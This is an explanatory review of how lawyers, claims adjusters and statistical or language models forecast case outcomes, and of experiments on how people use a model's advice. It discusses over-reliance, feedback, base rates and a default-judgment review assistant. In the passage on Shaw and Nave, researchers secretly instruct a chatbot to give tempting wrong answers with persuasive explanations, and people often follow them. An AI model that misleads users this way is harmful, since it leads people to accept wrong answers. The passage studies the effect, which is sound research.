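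In the group's earlier work, telling students about the bias did not reduce it. They expected their opponents to have it and thought they themselves were immune. Spamann got a similar result when he reminded some of his law students to answer as neutral observers. The gap between the two sides was 26 points with the reminder and 31 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance, although the sample was too small to rule out a moderate effect.

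Listing weaknesses did not make practising lawyers less confident. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues asked 212 of the 481 lawyers in their study for reasons they might miss their goal before they gave a probability. These 212 had an average confidence of 64.3%, the same as the other 269. Eighteen of the 212 declined to give a reason.

The difference may have several explanations. The students had only just read the file, and many had probably not thought about the other side's arguments until the exercise made them. A lawyer preparing for trial already knows the weak points and has decided how much they matter. The students also earned more if their predictions were accurate, while lawyers have to look confident to attract and keep clients. Finally, the students were guessing an amount that a judge had already set, while the lawyers were forecasting their own success. When the lawyers listed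 reasons for failure, only 3% mentioned the skill or preparation of the lawyers involved.

In these exercises, the biased person still decides how much each problem counts. An outside number avoids that weakness. Spamann cites an experiment by Mark Schweizer that came close to supplying one. Participants, who were not lawyers, estimated each input to a Bayesian calculation separately and then saw the result, and their bias disappeared. A model trained on past cases also supplies the inputs, and it gives the same answer whichever side uses it.

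A model's forecast can help the parties settle even if it only partly persuades them. In the earlier $100,000 dispute, with trial costs of $10,000 a side, the lawyers' estimates of 70% and 40% ruled out a settlement. Suppose both lawyers see a model's estimate of 52% and move halfway towards it, to 61% and 46%. The plaintiff should now accept anything above $51,000 and the defendant should pay up to $56,000, so a settlement is possible.

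This is a reason to try it, but it doesn't show that it works with lawyers, who can always decide that their case is the exception. The closest thing Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues recommended was feedback from other lawyers. ABA Journal's *Lawyers--Especially Men--May Be Too Optimistic About Case Outcomes, Survey Says* reports that they thought firms should build this feedback into the case management of senior litigators, who may not usually seek it.

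### How far claims staff disagree

Adjusters have no client to make them optimistic, but they still disagree with one another. An insurer can measure the disagreement with a noise audit, in which several employees value the same files independently. *Noise*, by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, describes an audit at a large insurance company whose executives expected any two employees to differ by about 10%. The typical difference between two claims adjusters was 43% of the average of their figures, and between two underwriters, who set premiums, it was 55%. If two adjusters' valuations of an injury claim averaged $50,000, a 43% difference could mean valuations of about $39,000 and $61,000.

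If the valuations follow a bell curve, a typical difference of 43% implies a standard deviation of around 45% of the claim's value. The spread in the averaging formula is at least this large, because the 45% leaves out any mistakes that all the adjusters make on the same claim.

An audit needs no outcomes, so it works for claims that settle or that nobody investigates. But it can't identify which adjuster was right, and a department whose adjusters all undervalued wrist injuries by the same amount would get a perfect score.

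A statistical model has no noise of this kind, since it gives the same figure for the same file every time. Language models are less dependable. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* warns that small changes in the wording of a request can greatly alter the answer. An insurer that uses a language model to value claims should probably audit it the way it audits its staff.

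### Three contests between lawyers and models

Legal IT Insider's *'Machine beats man' in CaseCrunch lawyer challenge* describes a contest held by a London start-up in October 2017. Lawyers and the company's model predicted whether complaints about mis-sold payment protection insurance had succeeded. This insurance covers loan repayments if the borrower cannot work. Martin, Quinn and colleagues ran the Supreme Court Forecasting Project, which tried to predict the outcome of every case in the term that began in October 2002, and reported it in *Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decision Making* (2004). *Using deep learning to predict outcomes of legal appeals* (De Menezes-Neto and Clementino, 2022) covers appeals from federal small-claims courts in north-eastern Brazil.

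| | Insurance complaints | US Supreme Court | Brazilian appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human forecasters | More than 110 lawyers, mostly new to the subject | 71 academics and 12 appellate lawyers | 5 judges and 17 court clerks |
| Human forecasts | 775 | 171, on 68 cases | 690 |
| Human score | 62.3% right | 59.1% right | Correlation of 0.13 |
| Model's score | 86.6% right | 75.0% right | Correlation of 0.37 |
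| Always guessing the usual result | Unknown | Perhaps two-thirds right | Correlation of 0 (79% right) |
| Same information for both | No | No | Yes |

All three compared the model with people, and none of them tested a combination.

The insurance contest has the widest margin between the model and the lawyers, but also the weakest design. One lawyer who attended objected that the participants had little time and no real experience of these complaints, while the model had the whole database. The founders replied that they had pointed the lawyers to sample cases, and that a computer will always have such advantages. Their reply is fair for deciding whether to buy the model, but not for judging whether it beats a specialist.

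The missing base rate is a bigger problem. If the ombudsman had rejected 85% of the complaints, a rule that always predicted rejection would have scored nearly as well as the model. It is also unclear whether the model was tested on the same decisions it was trained on. Its 86.6% score covers all 23,291 complaints for which the company obtained decisions. That would be a proper test only if the founders had trained the model on other decisions, or had repeatedly held back part of the data, trained it on the rest and tested it on the part held back.

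The Supreme Court project was much more careful. Its experts were distinguished, and 38 of them had clerked for a justice. They forecast cases in their own fields and could consult anything they liked. The researchers posted every forecast on a website before the oral argument, so the results could not have influenced the forecasts. The model used only six crude facts about each case, such as the court it came from, the type of party appealing and whether the lower court's ruling was liberal or conservative. Its advantage was its training on all 628 cases that the same nine justices had already decided together.

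The margin somewhat overstates the model's advantage. The Court reverses about two-thirds of the decisions it reviews in a typical term, so predicting a reversal every time would probably have beaten the experts too, and finished only about six cases behind the model. The comparison also scores each expert's forecast separately. When the researchers took the majority view on each case, the experts were right on 40, wrong on 21 and evenly split on 7. If they had broken the ties with the same success rate, they would have been right about 65% of the time, and the model's lead would no longer have been statistically significant. The experts were also slightly better at predicting individual justices' votes, with 67.9% right against the model's 66.7%.

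The model predicted outcomes more accurately than the experts largely because it was better at predicting Justice O'Connor, whose vote often decided the case. The experts did best on narrow questions of procedure. In one such case, all three experts correctly predicted that the Court would unanimously uphold the ruling, while the model predicted a 5–4 reversal. There were only eight cases of this kind, but they are consistent with the idea that lawyers' knowledge of the particular statute helps most when politics has the least influence on the decision.

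The Brazilian study gave the model and the experts the same information, the full text of the first court's ruling. It trained the model on 612,961 appeals decided up to March 2018 and tested it on later ones. Because panels upheld 79% of the rulings, the study scored the forecasts with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect forecasts and 0 for guesses that carry no information. The scores imply that, if the model and the experts had each marked 21% of the appeals as likely to succeed, which was the true rate, about half of the model's picks would have been right, compared with 31% of the experts' and 21% of picks made at random.

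These experts had an average of eight years' experience with small claims. They had the same information as the model, but neither saw the appeal itself, which a judge or clerk would ordinarily read before predicting whether it would succeed. The study shows that the model predicted outcomes from the ruling better than the experts did. It does not show whether the experts would have matched the model if they had also read the arguments against the ruling.

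### How the result leaks into a forecast

Giving a model the judgment to read is the crudest form of leakage. Randomly dividing the cases into training and test sets causes a subtler form. Courts change their approach over time, and two similar appeals are more likely to end the same way if they are decided in the same month. A model trained on some of that month's decisions and tested on the others has information that no lawyer had when the appeals were pending. De Menezes-Neto and Clementino therefore divided their cases by date.

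Lera and colleagues took more precautions because they were forecasting lawsuits at every stage. They removed the filing that recorded the result and everything else filed that day or later. To look up how similar cases had ended or how often a law firm had won, their model could use only cases that had finished before the new one began.

A language model's training data may also include accounts of the case. In an example from *Promises and pitfalls*, GPT-4, a 2023 model, solved most programming problems that a contest website had published before the model's training data ended, and failed on those published afterwards. A language model that appears to predict a well-known judgment may likewise be reproducing it from training data, and removing the verdict from the text will not prevent that.

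### What settlement does to the training data

A model that predicts who wins can be trained only on decided cases, which are not a random sample of disputes. Suppose 1,000 people sue. Of their claims, 600 are strong and would win 90% of the time at trial, and the other 400 would win 50% of the time. If 95% of the strong claims and 60% of the others settle, 190 cases go to trial and the plaintiffs win 107 of them, or 56%. If all 1,000 had gone to trial, plaintiffs would have won 74%.

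A model trained on cases that reached trial might still forecast correctly if it could tell strong claims from the others. It cannot do so when cases settle because of facts missing from its data. For example, if insurers pay quickly whenever dashcam footage shows their driver at fault, and no data field records the footage, most cases that reach trial will lack it. The model will then undervalue the next claim that has such footage. An experienced claims lawyer knows what the footage is worth because she has settled such cases.

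The bias doesn't always run in one direction. In Lera and colleagues' data, about a quarter of the filings with the most predictable outcomes came from cases that later settled. The share rose to more than half at low to middling uncertainty and fell to about a third for the least predictable filings. Decided cases therefore over-represent both the clearest disputes and the most doubtful ones. The researchers acknowledge that some of this pattern follows automatically from how they measured uncertainty.

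Lera and colleagues counted settlement as a separate outcome, which keeps settled cases in the data but changes what the forecast means. A 70% chance of settlement is little help to a claimant deciding whether to accept $40,000, because it doesn't indicate how much the case would settle for. A model trained on settlement amounts would estimate that, but those amounts reflect the parties' optimism and the noise in their judgement.

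The three contests avoided the problem by using cases that ended in a decision, so forecasts could be scored against a clear outcome. But this meant none of them tested the forecast lawyers make most often, which is how much a case is worth when it will probably settle.

### Language models and undecided cases

The hardest test for a language model is to forecast a case before anyone knows the result. Recent work has come close to this test but has not run it. Experiments such as *Judge AI*, which gave a language model and judges the same appeal, measure how each applies the law rather than how well either forecasts.

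*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT 5.4 to forecast judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. The model read the facts and alleged violations in 30 freedom-of-expression cases and reasoned towards a ruling for or against the applicant. All 30 judgments were published in April 2025 or later, which makes it less likely that the model remembered them. But if the facts come from the court's own judgments, the court wrote them knowing the result. Thirty cases are also too few for a precise score. A model that got 24 right could have a true accuracy anywhere between about 63% and 90%.

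Lera and colleagues' study is much larger and does use forecasts made from the pending record, but a statistical model made them. With only basic facts such as the court, the type of case and the kinds of party, its forecasts were correct 58% of the time. Adding the text of the filings, the outcomes of similar cases and the records of judges and law firms raised this to 61%. Always guessing settlement, the most common outcome in the test data, would have been correct 45% of the time.

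The extra information improved accuracy by up to nine percentage points in cases that were already fairly predictable, but it did not help in the most uncertain ones, where a second opinion would be most useful. The forecasts did not become more certain as a case went on and the record grew. Only about one filing in twenty received a near-certain forecast of a win or a loss.

The researchers can't tell whether the remaining uncertainty lies in the law or in facts that only the parties know. If the parties' private information explains it, a lawyer could add most to a combined forecast in the cases where the model is weakest. If the law is unsettled, she may be guessing too. Asking lawyers to forecast the same pending cases would help separate the two explanations, but the study had no human forecasters.

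None of these studies scored a combined forecast from a lawyer and a model. The Supreme Court project offers the best hint that combining them might help, because its experts and its model relied on very different evidence, and forecasters who use different evidence tend to make different mistakes. Most of the experts said that the court a case came from and the identities of the parties were unimportant, but those facts made up half of the model's inputs.

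The model was right three times out of four. Even if the experts made different mistakes, letting them override it would have improved accuracy only if they corrected more than three times as large a share of its wrong forecasts as they spoiled of its right ones. They might have managed this by overriding it only on procedural questions, but that rule was drawn from eight cases whose outcomes were already known. Martin and colleagues published both sets of forecasts case by case, so anyone could calculate how often the experts were right when the model was wrong, and then test the rule on a later term.

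## Laboratory experiments on how people use a model's advice

Few researchers have measured how accurate lawyers are when they work with a model, but many have tested other people on other tasks. They typically give volunteers a series of cases with known answers, show some of the volunteers a model's advice, and count the right answers. The advice usually makes people more accurate, but when the model is better at the task than they are, they tend to do worse than if they had copied its answers.

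### Who is stronger alone

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the people alone, the model alone and the two together, so each could test for complementarity. The researchers expressed each result in standard deviations so that they could pool accuracy rates with other kinds of score.

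| Combination compared with | Which experiments | Average difference (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | All | +0.64 |
| The better of the two | All | −0.23 |
| The better of the two | Choosing between set options | −0.27 |
| The better of the two | Creating text, images or other content | +0.19 (could be chance) |
| The better of the two | People stronger than the model | +0.46 |
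| The better of the two | Model stronger than people | −0.54 |

About 85% of the results came from decisions between fixed options. MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024) gives spotting deepfakes and diagnosing patients as examples. Deciding whether to pay or deny a claim would be another.

The last two rows matter most to an insurer. One of the pooled studies shows the contrast well because it used the same interface, the same group of participants and a model that was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People correctly spotted 55% of fake hotel reviews alone and 69% with the model. They identified 81% of birds alone and 90% with the model. The advice helped more on the reviews, but the combination beat both people alone and the model alone only on the birds.

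In both tasks, people and the model together could have done better than either alone. If their errors had been unrelated, at least one of them would have been right on 88% of the reviews and 95% of the birds. The model was equally accurate on both tasks, so a shortage of model errors can't explain the difference. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust someone else's answer. If so, the adjusters who most need a model's help are also the least able to judge when to trust it.

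In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the model's output, so the results are little guide to averaging or routing. Only three experiments assigned people and the model separate parts of the task in advance. Their four results averaged +0.22, but with so few results that could easily be chance. The models are also old by now. When people and the model perform about equally well, comparing the combination with the better of the two is slightly harsh, because luck helps decide which scores higher and the combination has to beat the luckier score.

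In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro and colleagues again found augmentation without complementarity on average, this time for generative AI and in almost entirely different experiments. Combinations did better on both measures when people and the AI handled different parts of the work. This is only a correlation, and experiments that divide the work may differ in other ways that explain it. AI agents found and read the papers, and the researchers checked only 30 at each stage. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) defines "synergy" differently, as the gain from working together that neither party's own contribution explains, so its results are not directly comparable with these.

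Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, offer a more hopeful reading of the 2024 results. They re-examined the 74 papers and found that the typical study gave people one session of about 30 cases, with no practice, and never told them the right answers, so people had little chance to learn when to trust the model. In the ten papers that gave feedback, people working with the model scored an average of +0.12 relative to the better of the two alone, compared with −0.17 without feedback. Neither figure is clearly different from zero, and none of the studies varied feedback while keeping everything else the same.

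### Answering before seeing the advice

The veterinary radiologists who entered a diagnosis first rarely changed it. Jain and colleagues also cite work by Buçinca and colleagues showing that requiring people to answer first can reduce over-reliance. But people who stick to their first answer also reject good advice, and whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on whether the person or the model is more accurate.

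Suppose an adjuster and a model disagree on 200 pay-or-deny claims, and the model is right on 120 of them and the adjuster on 80. If she decides before seeing the model's answer, then switches to it 30% of the time regardless of which of them is right, she fixes 36 mistakes and makes 24 new ones, ending with 92 correct decisions. If she sees the model's answer first and follows it 70% of the time, again regardless of which is right, she ends with 108. Deciding first reduces her over-reliance, meaning the claims on which she follows the model when it is wrong, from 56 to 24, but it also makes her less accurate. If she were right on 120 of the claims and the model on 80, deciding first would instead give her 16 more correct decisions than seeing the model's answer first.

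Requiring people to answer before they see the model's advice therefore improves decisions only if it makes them more selective about when to follow that advice, or if they were already more accurate than the model. It also leaves a record that the firm can use to find out whether its people or the model are more accurate.

Most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed asked participants for an answer before showing them the model's advice. Many claims systems show the model's figure from the start, so rates of over-reliance in those offices may be higher than the published ones.

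### The answer, the reasons and the evidence

A model can give people its answer, an argument for the answer, or the material it found. In a second part of their fact-checking research, Jain and colleagues compared these kinds of help in ten experiments with about 72 people each. The experiments used the 280 sentences on which the model was least confident. Only search results together with quoted evidence significantly improved people's overall accuracy.

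| What people saw | Accuracy when the model was right | Accuracy when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the model | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and the model's answer | 86% | Significantly worse than with nothing |
| The same, with the model's confidence | 84% | Significantly worse than with nothing |
| Two write-ups arguing for opposite answers | No significant difference | No significant difference |

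The model's reasoning and answer helped people a great deal when the model was right, but led people to abandon correct answers when it was wrong. The evidence was less persuasive and did no detectable harm. It consisted of word-for-word quotations with links to their source pages, so people could check them. Jain and colleagues suggest that the evidence may have been useful even when the model's conclusion was wrong.

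In a claims office, a model could show the adjuster evidence, such as two repair invoices with the same serial number, or a persuasive argument, such as a paragraph explaining why the claim looks inflated. A recommendation that cites pages of a court file contains both, and a busy reader may read the argument without opening the pages.

The larger collections of studies seem to conflict on the effect of explanations. The 2024 meta-analysis found that explanations made no significant difference to augmentation or complementarity, while *AutoAnalysis* found more augmentation where the AI gave explanations. One possible reason is that explanations make people follow the AI more. If the AI is more accurate than they are, following it more will raise their accuracy above what they could manage alone, but not above the AI's.

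Berger and colleagues found that feedback made a large difference in experiments where people saw explanations of the model's advice. Without feedback, a person and a model together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone, and with feedback they did 0.30 better. The 0.30 figure rests on only 24 comparisons and is very uncertain. Still, it makes sense that people need to see some explanations turn out wrong before they can tell good ones from bad.

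The evidence that showing a model's confidence reduces over-reliance is poor. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect on average. In Jain and colleagues' experiments, people who saw the model's answer with its confidence did significantly worse than unaided people when the model was wrong, even though its confidence was low on every one of these sentences. People seem to treat a displayed confidence of 60% as a reason to agree, though it should often prompt them to look again.

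Practice changed which kind of help was useful. When the researchers later returned to the same pool of participants, unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Evidence no longer made a significant difference on the hard sentences, and the full output, including the answer and confidence, made people less accurate overall. Experienced claims staff may be more like these later participants than like the beginners.

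### A further opinion

A second piece of advice might expose problems in the first. *Does More Advice Help?* found that extra opinions reduced over-reliance without increasing under-reliance when they mostly agreed with the model. Jain and colleagues instead gave people two write-ups from the same model that argued for different answers. People did about as well as they did with no help, whether the model's original answer was right or wrong. They may have ignored both write-ups.

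Independent opinions from other people were much more valuable. On the hard sentences, individuals who saw the model's evidence were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority view of several such people was right 84.5% of the time. When these majorities decided the hard sentences and the model decided the rest, overall accuracy was 91.3%, compared with 87.7% for the model alone and 89.3% when the people did not see its evidence. The combination therefore achieved complementarity on a task where the model was more accurate than the people.

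Few insurers will pay several adjusters to read the same file. The published figures imply that one person with the evidence would have raised overall accuracy to about 89.8%. More than half of the gain over the model therefore came from giving that person the right cases, and the rest came from asking more people.

### When the thing being looked for is rare

People often neglect base rates, so they forget that most flags for something rare may be false alarms. As von Felten and colleagues note, even physicians often give a test's detection rate when asked how likely a patient with a positive result is to have the disease. Similarly, an adjuster who learns that a fraud model "catches 80% of fraud" could easily assume that 80% of the claims it flags are fraudulent.

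Skewed training data can make people worse at using a model's advice. Von Felten and colleagues asked 46 online participants to decide whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. Each participant used one model trained on balanced data and another trained on data with too many dengue cases. Participants were worse at telling when to follow the skewed model's advice. The model's bias towards dengue and participants' tendency to overlook how rare dengue is also reinforced each other. With the balanced model, participants' reliance on the advice improved over time.

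Developers of fraud models often add extra fraudulent claims to the training data, because otherwise the model has too few to learn from. Unless they correct for this afterwards, the model's scores will be too high. Telling adjusters what share of past flags proved right is an easy precaution, and a count such as "one in fifteen" is probably easier to use than a detection rate. But the experiment varied the training data and not the share of real cases that people saw, so it doesn't show whether adjusters stop looking carefully after fourteen false alarms in a row.

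### Predicting what defendants will do

Several experiments have used risk scores, which estimate the chance that a defendant released before trial will miss court or be arrested again. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, built a risk score from five facts about each defendant, such as age and earlier arrests. Their 554 online participants each read 25 short profiles and estimated the risk in steps of ten percentage points. Partly right answers earned partial payment, under a rule that on average paid people most for reporting their true beliefs. Courts had released all the defendants, so the researchers knew whether each one had missed court or been arrested again.

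Participants who saw the score made more accurate predictions than those who didn't, but they were still less accurate than the score itself. The more confident participants were, the worse they tended to perform, and their opinions of the score's accuracy were unrelated to its actual accuracy.

Green and Chen measured the score's influence by comparing average predictions for the same defendant with and without the score. If people predicted a 30% risk without the score, the score was 50%, and people who saw it predicted 40%, they had moved halfway and the influence was 0.5. When the score was higher than the average prediction made without it, its influence was 25.9% stronger for black defendants than for white ones. Participants were also 36.4% more likely to predict a higher risk than the score when the defendant was black. The score did not use race, but the profiles mentioned it, and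 part of what people added to the score was prejudice. These differences would not have shown up in an average accuracy figure.

Changing how or when people see the score can reduce racial disparity. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) discusses an earlier pretrial experiment in which every method of presenting a score led to some racial disparity, but the disparity was smallest when people made their own prediction first and then updated it. The paper also tested a system that learned when to show the score at all. The gap in error rates between racial groups was smaller than it would have been under the score alone, but it was smaller still among people who got no advice.

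Advice may also change how people act on an estimate. *Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, the NeurIPS abstract of a talk by Chen, reports that participants in experiments on pretrial release and lending became more risk-averse when given a model's risk assessments. An adjuster who sees fraud scores might similarly demand more proof before paying any claimant, including those with low scores.

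Nina Grgić-Hlača, Christoph Engel and Krishna Gummadi ran another experiment with lay people and real defendants' cases, *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance* (2019), which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite. The machine's advice had only a small effect on participants' predictions. Participants did not follow it more when they were told after each case what the defendant had gone on to do, or when they were paid for accuracy. This counts against the idea that people would follow advice more if they got feedback, although outcomes this unpredictable may be hard to learn from. Even a good risk score is often wrong, and a few dozen cases are not enough to show participants that it is more accurate than they are.

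### Better models and lazier reviewers

An insurer would expect a more accurate model to produce more accurate decisions. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, sets out why it might not. Imagine a reviewer who can either accept the model's answer or do the work to find the right one, and suppose the work costs her a fifth of what a right decision is worth. If the model has a 75% chance of being right, checking gains her 25 points of accuracy for a cost of 20, so she checks and is always right. If the model has an 85% chance, checking gains only 15 points. She accepts its answer and is wrong 15% of the time. (Real checking is imperfect, which makes the effect smaller.)

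To test this, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters at their normal hourly rates, with a bonus for accuracy. Each reviewed 44 applications for a software job, the first 12 for practice, and decided whether each applicant's mathematical ability was above a threshold. The applications came from an international survey of adult skills that had tested the applicants' mathematics, so the right answers were known. One group worked alone. The other groups received recommendations that were right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time, and knew how accurate theirs were.

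Recruiters did better with any of the three models than without one. Those with the 75% model did better than those with the 85% model, and they spent longer on each application. But the difference in performance was statistically significant only on a ten-point scale that also gave credit for well-placed confidence. On right-or-wrong decisions, it could have been due to chance. The weaker model may have helped recruiters judge when they were right without making them right more often, which is a weak reason to buy a less accurate one.

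Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the benefit of the weaker model, because they were more willing to depart from its advice. That willingness hurt their performance with the perfect model. Recruiters did not always follow its recommendations, even though they knew it was always right. The main analysis compares groups of recruiters with one another, not with the models working alone, so it shows augmentation but does not settle whether there was complementarity.

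The effect on effort, which seems better established than the effect on accuracy, is a reason to doubt that reviewers will keep correcting the same share of a model's errors as the model improves.

### Accepting wrong answers from a chatbot

The models in most of these experiments offered a recommendation or a score. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, instead gave people a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, which they could consult or ignore. People were asked to solve seven puzzles, each designed to have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents. Shaw and Nave secretly instructed the chatbot to give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others, each with a short explanation.

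In the first of three experiments, 238 people could use the chatbot and 121 worked alone. Those with the chatbot consulted it on just over half the puzzles. When it gave them a wrong answer, they followed it 79.8% of the time. They were more confident than the people who worked alone (77% versus 65%).

The 79.8% overstates over-reliance in the strict sense, because many of those people would have fallen for the tempting answer by themselves. People without the chatbot got 45.8% of the puzzles right, while people with it got 71.0% right when it was programmed to be correct and 31.5% when it was programmed to be wrong. If the wrong answers affected only those who opened the chat, they led to about 27 fewer right answers per 100 consultations, a large loss given that using the chatbot was optional. But the average of the two scores is about 51%, so a chatbot that was wrong roughly half the time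 left people slightly better off than no chatbot.

In the second experiment, a 30-second limit on each puzzle made participants less accurate. The researchers detected no change in how well participants could tell the chatbot's good advice from its bad advice.

In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42.3% of the time, while the other participants did so 20.0% of the time. Shaw and Nave take this as evidence that incentives and feedback reduce what they call "cognitive surrender", adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny.

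The accuracy figures are less encouraging. Each participant also did one puzzle without the chatbot.

| | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No incentive or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Incentive and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Motivated people did better in every column, but wrong advice lowered their accuracy by about 19 percentage points, against 12 for the others, as they had more right answers to lose. When the chatbot was available, motivated people got 63.3% of the puzzles right, about the same as on their own. The researchers introduced the payment and the feedback together, so it is impossible to tell which of them caused the difference.

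### Professionals with real caseloads

In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were novices, who are a poor match for claims staff. The differences between novices and professionals are not consistent. *AutoAnalysis* found that online crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants did. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, experienced recruiters did better than inexperienced ones when the model was mediocre and worse when it was excellent. An insurer whose adjusters are much better than its model might therefore see complementarity more often than these experiments suggest, while one with a very strong model might see more mistaken overrides.

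Professionals also know things that the model doesn't. In most of the experiments, the person and the model had much the same information, so the person could improve on the model only by reasoning better. An adjuster who has spoken to a witness has an advantage that few laboratory volunteers had. When Hemmer and colleagues gave people a photograph the model lacked, the person and model together did better than either alone. This extra information is the strongest reason to think that the laboratory average is too pessimistic for injury claims. The reason applies much less to routine claims, where the data already contain everything relevant.

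Real work falls furthest short of the experiments in the feedback people get. Some of Shaw and Nave's participants learned within seconds whether they were right, while an adjuster may wait two years for a judgment and will never get one if the claim settles. If Berger and colleagues are right about the importance of feedback, claims staff are like the people who read explanations and never found out which were wrong. A supervisor could partly make up for this by giving adjusters closed cases with known awards for practice.

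The experiments also differ from claims work in how often the model is wrong. Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong about half the time, and Jain and colleagues tested help on the sentences that were hardest for the model. A reviewer using a good claims model might see an error in one of every 20 or 50 files, over thousands of files. An experiment of about 30 cases can't show how months of this work affect her attention, though Dell'Acqua's results suggest that it declines.

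None of these experiments reproduced legal liability, which could lead people either to check a model's advice more carefully or to defer to it more. A lawyer who has to sign a filing has more reason to check it than a participant with 20 cents at stake has to check an answer. But if an insurer requires its adjusters to justify in writing every override but not every agreement, an adjuster who isn't sure is safest accepting the model's figure.

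## Controlled experiments with legal tasks

Experiments with hotel reviews and puzzles don't show whether people with legal training, working through real case files, make better use of a model's help. Researchers have tested this mostly on law students, who are easier to recruit than judges or adjusters. Most experiments compare people who have a model with people who don't, so they can show augmentation but not complementarity. A 2026 study of default judgments in Los Angeles also measured the model alone.

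### Default judgments in Los Angeles

When someone sued over a debt doesn't respond, the creditor can ask for a default judgment, which a court grants without a trial if the papers meet the legal requirements. Only 6% of defendants in debt-collection cases at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County respond, so usually only the court's staff check the creditor's papers. The staff review up to 30,000 of these requests a year and spend about four minutes on each.

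*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment to a debt buyer, a company that buys unpaid debts and collects them for itself. At least three trained law students checked each case independently, and the audit treated the majority view on each requirement as the right answer. By this standard, the court should have refused judgment in 4% of the cases, for example because the four-year time limit had passed. It should have reduced the amount in 10% and required corrections before judgment in 32%. In a sample of 92 requests, the court had refused none, although six had defects serious enough for refusal.

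The researchers worked with the court's judges and attorneys to build an assistant that checks each requirement. Software converts the scanned pages to text and retrieves the four or ten most relevant ones. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then picks out the quotations and tables that bear on the requirement. The software searches for each of these in the original file, discards any it can't find, and replaces the rest with text copied from the file. After this check, GPT-4.1 recommends "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", with a short explanation that links to the quoted passages. Checking quotations against the file should prevent invented ones, but the assistant can still miss a page or misread a real passage.

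To test it, the researchers gave 66 law students 80 minutes of training and then 12 cases each, with a limit of 10 minutes per case. Some students had the assistant, and the others had the same files and checklist without it. Those with the assistant were right on 5.3 percentage points more of the requirements and took 25.9% less time, which saved them about a minute and a half per case. (The results cover 204 case reviews in each group, about half as many as 66 students with 12 cases each would produce, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.)

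| Requirement | Defects in 204 reviews | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and claim within the time limit | 32 | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 14 | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | 19 | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Record of who has owned the debt | 6 | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Evidence that the debtor agreed to the debt | 0 | 95% | 96% | 98% |
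| Sworn declaration | 0 | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 18 | 90% | 93% | 91% |

The combination beat both the students and the assistant on six of the seven requirements, but its lead over the assistant was only one to three points and was not statistically significant. On the other requirement, it did worse than the assistant. Averaged over the seven, the students alone were right 88% of the time, the assistant 93% and the combination 94%. The study therefore gives strong evidence of augmentation but only weak evidence of complementarity. The assistant alone would have achieved about four-fifths of the combination's improvement in accuracy over the students.

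### Missed defects and false alarms

Only 89 of the 1,428 decisions each group made concerned a requirement that the papers failed to meet. Accuracy is a misleading measure when defects are this rare. The study's published rates allow a rough estimate of how many mistakes of each kind the students made.

| | Defects caught, of 89 | Sound requirements wrongly rejected, of 1,339 | All mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
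| Approving everything | 0 | 0 | 89 |
| Students alone | 67 | 145 | 167 |
| Students with assistant | 75 | 77 | 91 |

A reviewer who approved every request without reading it would have been slightly more accurate than the students with the assistant. But no court should want a reviewer who misses every defect, because a missed defect can cost a defendant part of her wages, while a false alarm usually leads to a second look or a corrected filing. Most of the measured gain came from fewer false alarms. The assistant helped students catch about eight more defects and wrongly reject 68 fewer requirements.

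Six of those eight came from comparing the amount requested with the complaint, the one requirement on which students with the assistant were less accurate than the assistant alone. They caught 17 of the 18 excessive requests, while students alone caught 11, but they also raised more false alarms. A court worried about overcharging might consider this the assistant's best result. When a defect should have prevented judgment altogether, students alone rejected the case in eight of 11 reviews and students with the assistant in nine of 11, but these numbers are too small to show much.

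Different students worked with and without the assistant, so Worledge and colleagues could measure over-reliance only by comparing the groups. When the assistant was wrong, students who saw its recommendation were generally a little less likely to be right than students who didn't, by a few cases per requirement. The researchers report that students still caught most of the assistant's roughly 106 mistakes. These students finished with 91 mistakes, so if they corrected more than half of the assistant's, they must also have overridden nearly 40 correct recommendations.

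The quotations may have limited over-reliance, since Jain and colleagues found that checkable evidence misled people less than a model's answer and reasoning did. But no group of students saw the recommendations without the quotations, so the trial didn't measure the quotations' effect.

### From students to court staff

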